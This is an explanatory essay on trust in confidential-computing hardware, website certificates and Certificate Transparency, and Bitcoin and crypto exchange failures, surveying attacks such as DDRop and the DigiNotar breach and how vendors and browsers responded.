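Intel dropped SGX from new consumer processors in 2021 but kept it on servers. SGX had mainly been used on PCs for copy protection, and the licensed software for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs needed it. Customers who had paid for discs and drives could no longer play the discs on new Intel PCs, because of a decision by a supplier they had not dealt with directly.

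### Why large memories lost a guarantee

Encryption hides the contents of memory but does not show that they are current. Someone who controls the memory could record the encrypted contents of one address, wait until the program changes them, and then put the old contents back. These still decrypt correctly, so a banking program that has just recorded a withdrawal would read the earlier balance. Freshness is the guarantee that a processor reads back the last value it wrote to an address.

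The first version of SGX used a tree of counters to provide freshness. Each small block of memory had a counter that went up with every write, and a checksum that depended on the counter. Each level of counters was protected by the level above, up to a few at the top stored inside the processor. If anyone restored an old block, a checksum somewhere in the tree would fail.

The tree used a lot of memory. Early chips reserved 128 MB for SGX, of which programs could use only about 96 MB. At the same ratio, a server with 1 TB of protected memory would give up 256 GB. A larger memory also needs a deeper tree. If each memory block holds 64 bytes and each group of counters covers eight groups below it, a memory of M bytes needs about

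levels = log₈(M / 64)

which gives 7 levels for 128 MB and 12 for 1 TB, rounding up. In the worst case the processor has to check every level before it can use the data.

Cloud customers wanted to protect virtual machines with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so TDX, SEV-SNP and the later server version of SGX encrypt memory without such a tree. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares the result to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

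Dropping the counters also weakened secrecy. Without a counter in the encryption, the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can learn to recognise common values without the key.

### Cheap devices on the memory bus

Both weaknesses matter to someone who can put a device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000.

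In September 2025 Van Bulck and colleagues at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM, an attack using an interposer that KU Leuven said cost less than €50. Intel and AMD had already fixed a related attack from 2024, BadRAM, by checking the memory for false addresses at start-up. The Battering RAM interposer behaves normally during that check. The attacker then flips a switch to make it redirect the processor's requests (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel (2025) described the result as arbitrary read and write access to memory that SGX protects. The device worked only with DDR4 memory, which newer servers no longer use.

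In the WireTap attack, also from September 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted an SGX signing key by passive eavesdropping, with less than $1,000 of equipment and in under 45 minutes. They used the key to join a blockchain's test network with a forged attestation, and the network sent them its secret seed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on protected hardware, gives the details.

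A month later the same group extended the method to DDR5, the current generation of server memory, and called the new attack TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it extracted keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, again for less than $1,000. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, puts the time needed at three minutes, while the Ritual engineer puts it at about fifteen. With a stolen key the researchers signed a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

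Unlike listening devices, DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, can change what is in memory. Its interposer makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor noticing, so the processor later reads old data as if they were new. The parts cost $159 per device when the team built ten, not counting labour or research. An attacker must control the server's software and make one short visit to install the interposer, but can do the rest remotely.

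On Intel TDX, the researchers dropped the writes that should have cleared a new table of memory addresses. Their own virtual machine could then access memory belonging to others. They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which let the operator copy its contents, and then restored the original data so that its attestation looked normal. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success. They also started a virtual machine with software they chose and replaced its recorded hash with that of a trusted virtual machine. The processor then signed the false report with its genuine key.

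Intel offers a stricter memory mode with added cryptographic checks, which stops the debug attack but not the forged report. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier attacks had only read data.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Guarantee broken | Vendor's position |
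|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Software on the machine | None | Secrecy of SGX memory and signing keys | Intel issued repairs |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Physical access and control of the software | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of SGX and SEV-SNP memory (DDR4) | Outside the threat model |
| WireTap, September 2025 | Physical access and control of the software | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of SGX signing keys (DDR4) | Outside the threat model |
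| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the software | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of keys in TDX and SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Outside the threat model |
| DDRop, September 2026 | One short visit and control of the software | $159 | Integrity of TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP memory, and truth of TDX reports | Physical attacks already excluded in 2025 |

### What "outside the threat model" means for a customer

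Intel and AMD learned of Battering RAM in February 2025, seven months before its publication. According to SecurityWeek, both replied that their products' threat models do not cover attacks that need physical access. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) said that the new research did not change this position. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. However, AMD did fix another physical attack that it considered out of scope, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

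AMD had published the exclusion of physical attacks in a technical paper, so customers who read it could have known. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what these products should withstand. The objection is fair to the extent that confidential computing is advertised as protection "even from the cloud provider", since the provider has the servers in its building. If physical attacks are excluded, the promise covers the provider's software and remote administrators, but not a technician who can open the servers.

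The vendors' defenders point to physical security at data centres. Large cloud companies have armed guards, biometric locks and cameras, and the Ritual engineer accepts that an outsider would struggle to get in and attach a device. Installing one in secret would take several people, any of whom might talk. The engineer quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google and has since moved to Apple. She says it is a mistake to think that the technology removes the need to trust the host. In her view, its purpose is to make it technically too expensive for anyone to compel a provider to disclose customers' data. She adds that a provider would be foolish to steal the data itself, since one whistleblower could destroy its business.

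In the incentive condition, the $159 is a small part of C for an attack inside a guarded data centre. Most of C comes from getting in and keeping accomplices quiet. The guards also raise p, and a large company's reputation supplies L. Each of these is an institutional safeguard. Glaze's argument is persuasive for a provider acting on its own, but weaker where a government gives the order. According to the Ritual engineer, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These are demands for records that come with a gag order, so the customer would not find out.

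Guards also can't stop an attacker who owns the machine. An attacker can buy a server, take it home, steal its signing key and use the key to forge reports. This costs about $1,000 plus the price of the server, and the attacker can use the same key to deceive many victims until the vendor learns of the theft and revokes it. DVD player keys had the same weakness. A customer can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from processors that a known cloud company has registered, but then relies on that company's register.

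The Ritual engineer points out that spreading the work over many operators strengthens integrity but weakens secrecy. If ten operators run the same calculation, one honest operator can expose a wrong answer, but any dishonest one can leak a secret they all hold. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one leaks the secret is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single operator.

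### Attacks without a screwdriver

The exclusion of physical attacks would matter less if the protection against software attacks were reliable, but several results from 2026 show that operators can defeat SEV-SNP without touching the hardware.

The Fabricked attack exploited how AMD's processors set up routes to memory during start-up. It let a malicious cloud host read and change a customer's protected memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time and needed neither physical access nor any code inside the victim's machine. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists firmware updates for a flaw of this kind and the version numbers that should appear in attestations after updating. A customer can use those numbers to refuse a server that the operator has not updated.

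Routing remained vulnerable after the repair. *Mior* (2026), published in September, describes another attack on the same system. AMD's security processor must fill in the table of memory ownership before any customer's machine can start safely. The attack redirects the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so that processor's checks pass while the real table stays empty. The host can again read customers' memory and forge reports. *SKYFALL* reports another flaw in the processor's cache that leaks data from protected virtual machines to privileged software.

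Some software attacks also fall outside the threat model. TDXRay, by researchers at UC San Diego, CISPA and Google, reconstructed what users had typed to a language model inside an encrypted TDX machine. The host tracked which parts of memory the model used as it split the text into tokens, and worked out the words from the pattern without breaking the encryption. AMD reviewed the paper for its own products and, in a response also titled *TDXRay*, classed the techniques as known behaviour that its threat model excludes. It advises programmers to write software whose memory use does not depend on secret data, which leaves customers to supply part of the protection themselves.

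### Which machine is answering?

Attestation has a further limit even when nobody has broken the hardware. Every machine that runs the same software produces the same hash, and the report need not show who owns the machine or where it is. Google, for example, publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines. The Ritual engineer points out that someone could run this firmware in a basement and get a TDX report that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

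Web connections use a protocol called TLS, in which the client and server agree on keys and encrypt their traffic. Attested TLS adds a hardware report, so the client can check the server's software before sending anything. The client must also be sure that the report describes the machine at the other end of the connection.

In July 2026, research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that a client cannot be sure an attestation report comes from the server it is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises the work, which tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection. None of them prevented an attacker from relaying the report, so a client could verify a legitimate server but encrypt its data for a compromised one. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and a product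 from the German company Edgeless Systems.

The finding makes the physical attacks more serious. An attacker who can divert a connection does not need to enter the guarded building, because one compromised machine elsewhere may be enough. The attacker still has to get between the client and the server, which is easy for a network operator or a government and hard for most other people.

Cloud companies differ in how they deal with the question of where a machine is running. Microsoft adds its own signature to show that a machine is in its Azure cloud, but the hardware report beneath that signature describes Microsoft's software layer, which the customer cannot fully check. Amazon's Nitro system signs everything itself, and Amazon does not claim that it can withstand an Amazon insider with physical access. Intel has proposed that operators sign a statement for each processor they control,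 which would let a customer reject a machine that no known company vouches for. The scheme is voluntary, and Intel had not yet released the tools for it when the Ritual engineer wrote.

The IETF, the standards body for internet protocols, is working on attested connections and has made formal verification part of the process. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a protocol does what its designers intend. In an ordinary web connection, the website's certificate identifies whose server the browser has reached, based on a check by the company that issued it, but does not show what software the server runs.

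## Website certificates and public logs, 1995 to now

A browser connecting to a bank must check that the server belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the connection. It relies on a certificate, a signed file that ties a domain name to a public key. Netscape published the first version of this system in 1995, mainly so that people would feel safe typing card numbers into web pages. In 2011 a forged certificate let someone intercept the Google traffic of perhaps 300,000 people. The fix that followed has held up better than most copy protection or protected hardware.

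### How a browser decides that a site is genuine

Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates, in four steps.

1. The bank creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to an authority.
2. The authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking it to place a certain file on the site, and then signs the certificate.
3. The bank's server sends the certificate to each visitor's browser and proves that it holds the matching secret key.
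4. The browser checks the signature and looks for the authority on a list that comes with the browser or the operating system.

Most authorities keep their main key, the root, offline. They use it to certify intermediate keys, which they use for daily signing. The browser therefore follows a chain of signatures up to a root on its list.

A certificate shows only that whoever runs the server controlled its domain when the authority checked. So a fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's domain name can get a valid certificate for it.

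The larger weakness is that any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any domain. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted about 600 such authorities in *Operation Black Tulip* and concluded that the whole system was only as secure as the weakest of them. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a break-in during a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one break-in would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. A bank could not protect itself by paying for a careful authority, because an attacker would target a careless one instead. ENISA noted that websites therefore had little incentive to choose a careful one.

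### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that began in 1998 as a notaries' venture, issued certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. In *Black Tulip*, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed a break-in at the company for the security firm Fox-IT. The intruder entered through DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the signing servers on 1 July and issued the first forged certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 forgeries and could not rule out more.

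DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module in a heavily secured room, and staff had to activate them with smartcards. But some servers signed routine lists automatically, so their keys were active. An intruder who controlled one of these servers could have the module sign a forged certificate without extracting the key.

DigiNotar's staff discovered the forgeries on 19 July, when a routine test, once repaired, found certificates that did not match the office records. They revoked the ones they knew about, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem, but they had missed a certificate valid for every address ending in google.com. They did not promptly tell the government or their customers.

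In August someone used that certificate against people in Iran. The attacker probably corrupted the address records that internet providers there relied on, so that browsers looking for Gmail reached the attacker's server instead. Most browsers then accepted the forged certificate. Many browsers also check with the authority whether a certificate is still valid, and investigators used DigiNotar's records of those queries to estimate roughly how many people were affected. The queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them Iranian. The check did not protect these users because, as Prins (2011) explained in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, such servers normally answered "good" when they had no record of a certificate. DigiNotar did not change this until 1 September.

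The attack was discovered because its targets included Google. Chrome ran an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, and on 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted the resulting warning on a support forum. Chrome ran no such check for most of the other names on the forged certificates, which included Skype, Facebook and the CIA.

The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's log files, which were stored on the compromised servers, so nobody could list every certificate that needed revoking. Browser makers therefore had to stop accepting all DigiNotar certificates. The Dutch government withdrew its own trust on 3 September and took over the company's operations, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. The tax administration's certificates were exempt from the mass revocation that November because it had taken extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk.

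DigiNotar had passed its audits, and in November 2010 PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified its management system for three years, subject to yearly checks. Ten months later, Prins reported that a single user name and password opened all the signing servers, and that the password was easy to find by trial and error. The public web servers ran outdated software, and the servers he examined had no antivirus protection. Frantzen (2011) reported in *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates* that the Dutch telecoms regulator had concluded that DigiNotar fell short of the audited standard on quite a few points. Either the auditors, whom certificate authorities hire themselves, had missed these weaknesses, or most of the weaknesses had arisen within months of the certification.

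Browser makers could remove DigiNotar because it was small. The same intruder appears to have broken into Comodo that March, since the investigators found the same signature phrase in both cases. Comodo had about a quarter of the world market, and ENISA suggested that an authority of that size might be too large to fail.

### Certificate Transparency

In *Certificate Transparency* (2013), the Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper proposed that authorities publish every certificate where the domain's owner could see it. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to several public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is its operator's promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, typically a day. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate, and browsers reject certificates without them.

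The scheme would be of little use if log operators could quietly delete embarrassing entries. To prevent this, each log arranges its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The log hashes each certificate, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, the root of the tree. (This root has nothing to do with an authority's root key.) With eight certificates, numbered 0 to 7, the tree looks like this:

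```
                  root
              /          \
         H0123            H4567
         /   \            /   \
      H01     H23      H45     H67
      / \     / \      / \     / \
    H0  H1  H2  H3   H4  H5  H6  H7
```

The operator signs the root and publishes it. To prove to a checker that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes H2, H01 and H4567. The checker hashes the certificate to get H3, combines it with H2 to get H23, combines that with H01 to get H0123, and combines that with H4567. If the result equals the signed root, the certificate is in the log. With a sound hash function, the operator cannot in practice fake this proof.

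Each extra hash in a proof doubles the number of certificates the tree can hold. For n certificates, a proof needs at most

hashes = log₂(n), rounded up

A proof needs 3 hashes for a log of 8 entries and 20 for a log of a million. A log of a billion needs 30, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof takes 960 bytes, so a phone could check it without downloading the log.

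A similar proof shows that the log's earlier entries have not changed. When the log held the first four certificates, its root was H0123. After it has grown to eight, the operator supplies H4567. Anyone who kept the old root can combine it with H4567 and compare the result with the new root. If the operator had altered or removed one of the first four certificates, the two would not match. Apple's public log of the software on its AI servers serves the same purpose.

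An operator could still keep two versions of a log and show one to the public and the other to a victim. Laurie and colleagues pointed out that two conflicting signed roots would prove the fraud, but somebody has to compare them, and their specification left how to do that for a later document. Browser makers reduce the risk by requiring timestamps from more than one log. In 2018 slides for the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules, Apple asked for two timestamps on certificates valid for less than 15 months and up to five on longer ones.

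Laurie and colleagues wrote that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissue". An authority can still sign a bad certificate, and browsers will accept it if it has timestamps, but the domain's owner can now find out. If browsers had required logging in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to log the google.com certificate for it to work, and it would have been visible to Google about a day after 10 July, not seven weeks later.

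In the incentive condition, a log raises p but has little effect on C. Someone who can act on what the log exposes still has to impose the penalty.

### Why authorities complied

Voluntary logging could not have worked, because a careless or dishonest authority would have stayed out. Browser makers could require logging, since a website has no use for a certificate that browsers reject. Google's *Certificate Transparency*, a guide to Chrome's rules, lists three stages. From January 2015, Chrome required logging for "extended validation" certificates, which involve a check on the company as well as the domain, and withheld their special status if they were not logged. From June 2016, it required logging for all new certificates from Symantec, one of the largest authorities. The rule for all other authorities applied to certificates issued after 30 April 2018. SecurityWeek reported that Google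 had first planned it for October 2017. *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* (O'Brien, 2018) told the authorities that visitors to a site that did not comply would see a full-page warning. Safari, Edge and Firefox now enforce logging too.

In 2015, Google found in the logs a google.com certificate that one of Symantec's brands had issued without permission. In January 2017, a post on a Mozilla forum listed more questionable certificates. An investigation found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time that their security was deficient. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual removal of trust. Chrome stopped accepting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Browser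 makers could remove a very large authority, but they had to give its customers more than a year to move, so ENISA's worry about size was only partly right.

The logs have since made removal easier. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Entrust, a large authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, but did not allege that anyone had used an Entrust certificate in an attack. Entrust blamed a misreading of the industry's rules, and its *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) described the further errors that followed as unrelated to security. Google first set Chrome's cut-off for the end of October, then moved it to 11 November. Apple followed on 15 November and Mozilla on 30 November, according to DigiCert's *Entrust Distrust Banner*.

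Certificates that Entrust had logged before the cut-off continued to work until they expired. Browsers can use the logs' timestamps to separate old certificates from new ones, rather than rely on the start date, which an authority writes itself and could backdate. Letting old certificates expire normally makes the threat of removal more believable, because browser makers can carry it out without breaking thousands of websites overnight.

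### A test in October 2026

On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had generated eight of its intermediate keys with almost no randomness. Since April 2025, anyone had been able to work out the secret keys from the public certificates. An attacker with one of those keys could have impersonated any website, as DigiNotar's intruder had done.

This time outsiders could check whether anyone had forged certificates. The logs contained none from the eight intermediates, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a site about the case. Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox would have rejected a forged certificate without timestamps from the logs, so their users could not have been victims. Firefox and Chrome blocked the keys on the day of the report, and Apple and Microsoft did so within three days. Chrome's block took effect without an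 update or a restart, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026).

The reassurance does not extend to other software. Many programs other than browsers accept certificates from the same authorities but ignore the logs, and some also ignore revocations. They needed an update to stop trusting the keys, and the logs cannot show whether anyone attacked their users in the preceding 18 months.

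eMudhra announced that it would leave the business. It still had another root on Chrome's list, and the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explained that the company had not shown convincingly that its other keys were safe. Chrome set a cut-off for that root too, again using the log timestamps.

### Who watches and who decides

A public log exposes a bad certificate only if someone checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service that looks up website addresses, without permission from Cloudflare, which runs the service. Cloudflare acknowledged in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it had learned of the certificates from outsiders. It found no evidence of abuse.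 Fina told reporters that it had issued the certificates for internal testing.

Cloudflare is a security company that runs public logs itself. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes Cloudflare as explaining that it had too many names to review by hand and had not turned on alerts for all of them because the alerts were so noisy. A small charity or local newspaper is unlikely to do better unless its hosting company watches the logs for it.

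Logging also reduces privacy somewhat, because anyone can read the names on the certificates, including those of unannounced products and internal systems. Google refused to support hidden names in Chrome, arguing that attackers and untrustworthy certificate authorities would use them too. But it lets employers switch off the logging requirement for chosen sites on the computers they manage.

The system now depends on a handful of browser makers. Google has the most influence, since it makes the most popular browser, runs several logs and owns a certificate authority that competes with those it judges. Other browser makers limit that influence somewhat by keeping their own lists, and on iPhones, Apple's rules prevent Chrome from using Google's list. But few websites can do without Chrome's users, so a decision by Google is often enough to force a change. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome’s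 March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that from March 2027 Chrome will show warnings on sites whose certificates depend on certain older authority keys. The owners of those sites will have to replace their certificates before then.

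## Bitcoin and the blockchains sold to companies, 2008 to now

The public record of website certificates works because a few browser makers enforce it. Bitcoin, which started in January 2009, keeps a public record of payments and is meant to work without such enforcers. Satoshi Nakamoto's 2008 paper proposing it, *Bitcoin*, promised "a system for electronic transactions without relying on trust". Nakamoto is a pseudonym, and the author has never come forward.

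Nakamoto objected that banks and card companies have to settle disputes, and so can reverse payments. The risk of reversal leads sellers to ask customers for more information than they would otherwise need, and the cost of handling disputes makes very small payments uneconomic. Nakamoto argued that irreversible payments would protect sellers, and that buyers could use escrow, in which someone holds the money until the goods arrive.

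The computer scientist Nick Szabo had already made a more general case against such intermediaries in *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* (2001). He argued that a designer who assumes a trustworthy third party adds a weakness that someone will have to fix by other means. The 2011 break-in at DigiNotar was a good example.

### How the network agrees on who paid whom

The owner of a bitcoin passes it on by signing a message that names the new owner's public key. Anyone can check the signature, but it does not show whether the owner has already signed the same coin over to somebody else. A bank prevents this double spending by keeping everyone's balance in its own books. Nakamoto proposed announcing every payment publicly and having the network agree on the order of payments.

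1. Users send their signed payments to the computers on the network.
2. Some of these computers, called miners, gather payments into a block and add the hash of the previous block.
3. Each miner keeps changing a number in its block until the block's hash begins with a required number of zeros. This is proof of work.
4. The first miner to succeed sends its block to the others, who check that every payment is valid and that no coin has been spent before.
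5. They accept the block by building the next one on top of it, and the successful miner collects new coins and fees.

With a sound hash function, the only way to find a suitable number is to keep trying. Finding a hash that begins with k zero bits takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about a million for 20 zero bits. Anyone can then check the result with a single calculation. The network adjusts the requirement so that a new block appears about every ten minutes.

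Later blocks protect earlier ones because each contains the hash of the one before. If someone alters an old payment, the hash of its block changes and no longer matches the hash in the next block. The network follows whichever chain contains the most work, so the forger has to redo the work for that block and every block after it, and overtake the honest miners as they keep adding more.

### An attacker's chances

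Suppose a buyer pays for a car in bitcoin, waits for the keys, and secretly builds another chain in which the coins go back to the buyer. Let q be the buyer's share of all computing power and p the honest miners' share. If q is smaller than p, the chance of ever catching up from z blocks behind is

(q/p)ᶻ

With 10 per cent of the computing power, that is (1/9)⁶ for six blocks, or about one in 531,000. But the buyer has been working in secret while the seller waited and may have found some blocks already. Nakamoto estimated this head start with a Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counting random events, whose average here is λ = zq/p, or about 0.67 blocks. Allowing for every possible head start gives

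P = 1 − Σ (λᵏe^(−λ)/k!) × (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed from k = 0 to z

For six blocks, the chance is about 0.024 per cent, or one in 4,100. Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners took exactly the average time to find their six blocks. Mathematicians have since dropped that assumption and put the chance at about 0.06 per cent, or one in 1,700. The seller is still fairly safe, but has to wait much longer if the attacker is larger.

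| Attacker's share of computing power | Blocks needed to get the risk below 0.1% (Nakamoto's figures) | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | 2 hours |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | 2½ days |

An attacker with half the computing power or more would eventually catch up. Even then, the attacker could not spend other people's coins or create extra ones, because the other computers would reject the block. Nakamoto thought anyone with that much computing power would earn more by mining honestly than by undermining the value of their own coins.

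In the incentive condition, proof of work creates C, the cost of cheating. An attack also lowers the price of the attacker's own coins, which imposes part of L, the loss that follows, without a court. Copy protection and protected hardware have nothing similar. But this loss does not deter a government that wants to destroy Bitcoin, or a speculator who has bet on a lower price.

### What has held

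In almost 18 years, nobody is known to have forged a signature on Bitcoin's ledger, or to have bought enough computing power to reverse a payment once many more blocks had been added after it. The software has had bugs, though. In August 2010 someone used one to create 184 billion bitcoins from nothing. The developers released a fix within hours, and the miners abandoned the chain that contained the false coins. In March 2013 two versions of the software disagreed about a block, and the chain split in two. The developers ended the split by persuading large miners to go back to the older version.

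Smaller blockchains have done worse, because an attacker can rent enough computing power to outpace their miners. Ethereum Classic suffered several such attacks in 2019 and 2020, and exchanges that had accepted its coins lost millions of dollars.

Systems built on top of Bitcoin also have their own faults. The Liquid Network holds bitcoins and issues tokens that stand for them. Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026) describes a software bug in the network that let attackers exchange worthless tokens for $320 million in bitcoin. Bitcoin's own rules had not failed, but they include no check on whether the tokens behind a payment are worth anything.

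### Coins held by exchanges

Most people buy coins through an exchange and leave them there. The exchange holds the secret keys and records each customer's balance in its own database, as a bank does. On the public ledger, the coins belong to the exchange. The customer has a claim on a company, the arrangement Bitcoin was supposed to make unnecessary.

Mt. Gox, an exchange in Tokyo, once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading. It filed for bankruptcy in February 2014, saying that about 850,000 bitcoins were missing, most of which belonged to customers. Thieves had been taking coins since 2011, but customers did not notice because the balances on their screens did not change. Mt. Gox later found 200,000 of the coins in an old wallet, and its creditors began to receive coins in 2024.

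FTX failed in November 2022 because its managers had lent customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm that also belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and about $8 billion was missing. FTX advertised software that automatically closed accounts whose losses grew too large, but its programmers had exempted Alameda. Customers could not have seen this on any blockchain. A court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Bankruptcy lawyers recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their holdings at the time of the collapse, but not the later rise in the price of their coins.

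### Valid signatures on the wrong payments

Exchanges have since worked harder to protect their keys, and thieves have looked for ways to get exchanges to use those keys on the thieves' behalf. In February 2025 attackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed approval from several people, who signed on separate devices. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the signing software, and altered the web page that Bybit's staff used. The page showed a routine transfer, but the staff were signing an instruction that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

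On 29 October 2026 thieves took about four times as much, roughly $6.3 billion, from Binance, the largest exchange. Most of it left within about 20 minutes. According to Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, Binance found no sign that any key had leaked. It first suspected an engineer's laptop, which the attackers could have used to submit their own withdrawals, and later reported other points of entry. A busy exchange keeps some wallets online and lets software approve payments from them. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, notes that one of the wallets had handled more than 31 million transactions, far too many for anyone to review.

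The affected networks worked correctly. The signatures were valid, so the networks accepted the payments, and under Nakamoto's design nobody could reverse them. Recovering any of the money depended on companies. Some of it was in stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for a dollar each and can usually freeze. Reuters' *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) reports that the issuers froze roughly half of what the thieves took.

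The thieves had expected issuers to freeze the stolen stablecoins. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes how they swapped $325 million of stablecoins for $285 million of ether, which nobody can freeze, and so gave up about 12 per cent of the money. The first freezes came less than an hour after the theft began.

The FBI blamed North Korea, as it had for the Bybit theft. According to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, the FBI also asked exchanges and the operators of blockchain computers to block transactions from a list of addresses. Binance promised to cover the losses itself. Two days after the theft, it reported that it had replaced 90 per cent of the missing assets, using an emergency fund, part of an insurance fund and its own treasury (Binance, 2026).

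*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) puts losses at $8.74 billion by early November, against $2.51 billion in all of 2025. Without the Binance theft, the 2026 figure would be about $2.4 billion. Trackers count differently, and *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives $2.9 billion for 2025, from nearly 150 incidents. On either count, the Bybit theft accounted for more than half of 2025 losses.

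Customers can avoid exchanges by keeping their own keys, but then they depend on whoever makes the device or program that holds the keys. Coldcard is a small device that stores keys offline. In the summer of 2026, thieves emptied more than 5,200 addresses belonging to its users, according to *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026). A person who loses coins this way has no exchange to ask for a refund.

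### Miners, validators and developers

Nakamoto described proof of work as "one-CPU-one-vote" and expected ordinary computers to do it. Miners now use specialised machines, most of them from one manufacturer, and share their income through pools. A pool's operator usually chooses which payments go into a block. In 2025 two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, produced about half of all new blocks.

Pools do not own most of the machines, so their members can leave. In 2014 a pool called GHash.io briefly reached half of Bitcoin's computing power. Some members left, and the pool promised to stay below 40 per cent. The ability to leave limits a pool's power, but only if members notice its size and care about it. A large pool pays them the same on average as a small one, with less variation from day to day.

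Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, gave up proof of work in 2022. Validators now create its blocks. They deposit coins as security and lose some of them if they provably cheat. This uses far less electricity, but it has encouraged concentration, because many people deposit through a service. The largest service, Lido, at one point handled almost a third of all deposited ether. Validators who together hold more than a third of the deposits can stop the network from making blocks final.

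A small group of developers maintains the software that most of Bitcoin's computers run. They cannot force anyone to install a new version, and a long dispute over block size ended in 2017 when some users left to start a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash. In emergencies, however, almost everyone follows the developers. A repair in 2010 rewrote the ledger, which nobody is supposed to do, but few bitcoin holders objected because it removed 184 billion extra coins.

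### What a proof of reserves leaves out

After FTX failed, many exchanges started publishing a "proof of reserves" to show that they still had their customers' coins. The exchange shows that it controls certain wallets, for example by signing a message with their keys. It then puts all customers' balances into a hash tree, like the one in a certificate log, so that each customer can check that their own balance is included in the total. Binance adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets customers verify the sums without revealing anything else about each other's accounts. Binance said the proof after the theft would take 40 to 50 hours to compute.

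The method would probably have exposed FTX. A balance sheet that leaked during the collapse listed $1.4 billion of bitcoin owed to customers and no bitcoin held. But the method is much weaker against an exchange that prepares for the test. An exchange that owes its customers 10,000 bitcoins and has lost 3,000 of them could pass by borrowing 3,000 from a lender just before the snapshot.

| Invented figures, in bitcoins | Before the loan | On the day of the snapshot |
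|---|---|---|
| Coins in the exchange's wallets | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| Owed to customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Owed to the lender | 0 | 3,000 |
| Published reserves, as a share of customers' balances | 70% | 100% |
| Coins minus all debts | −3,000 | −3,000 |

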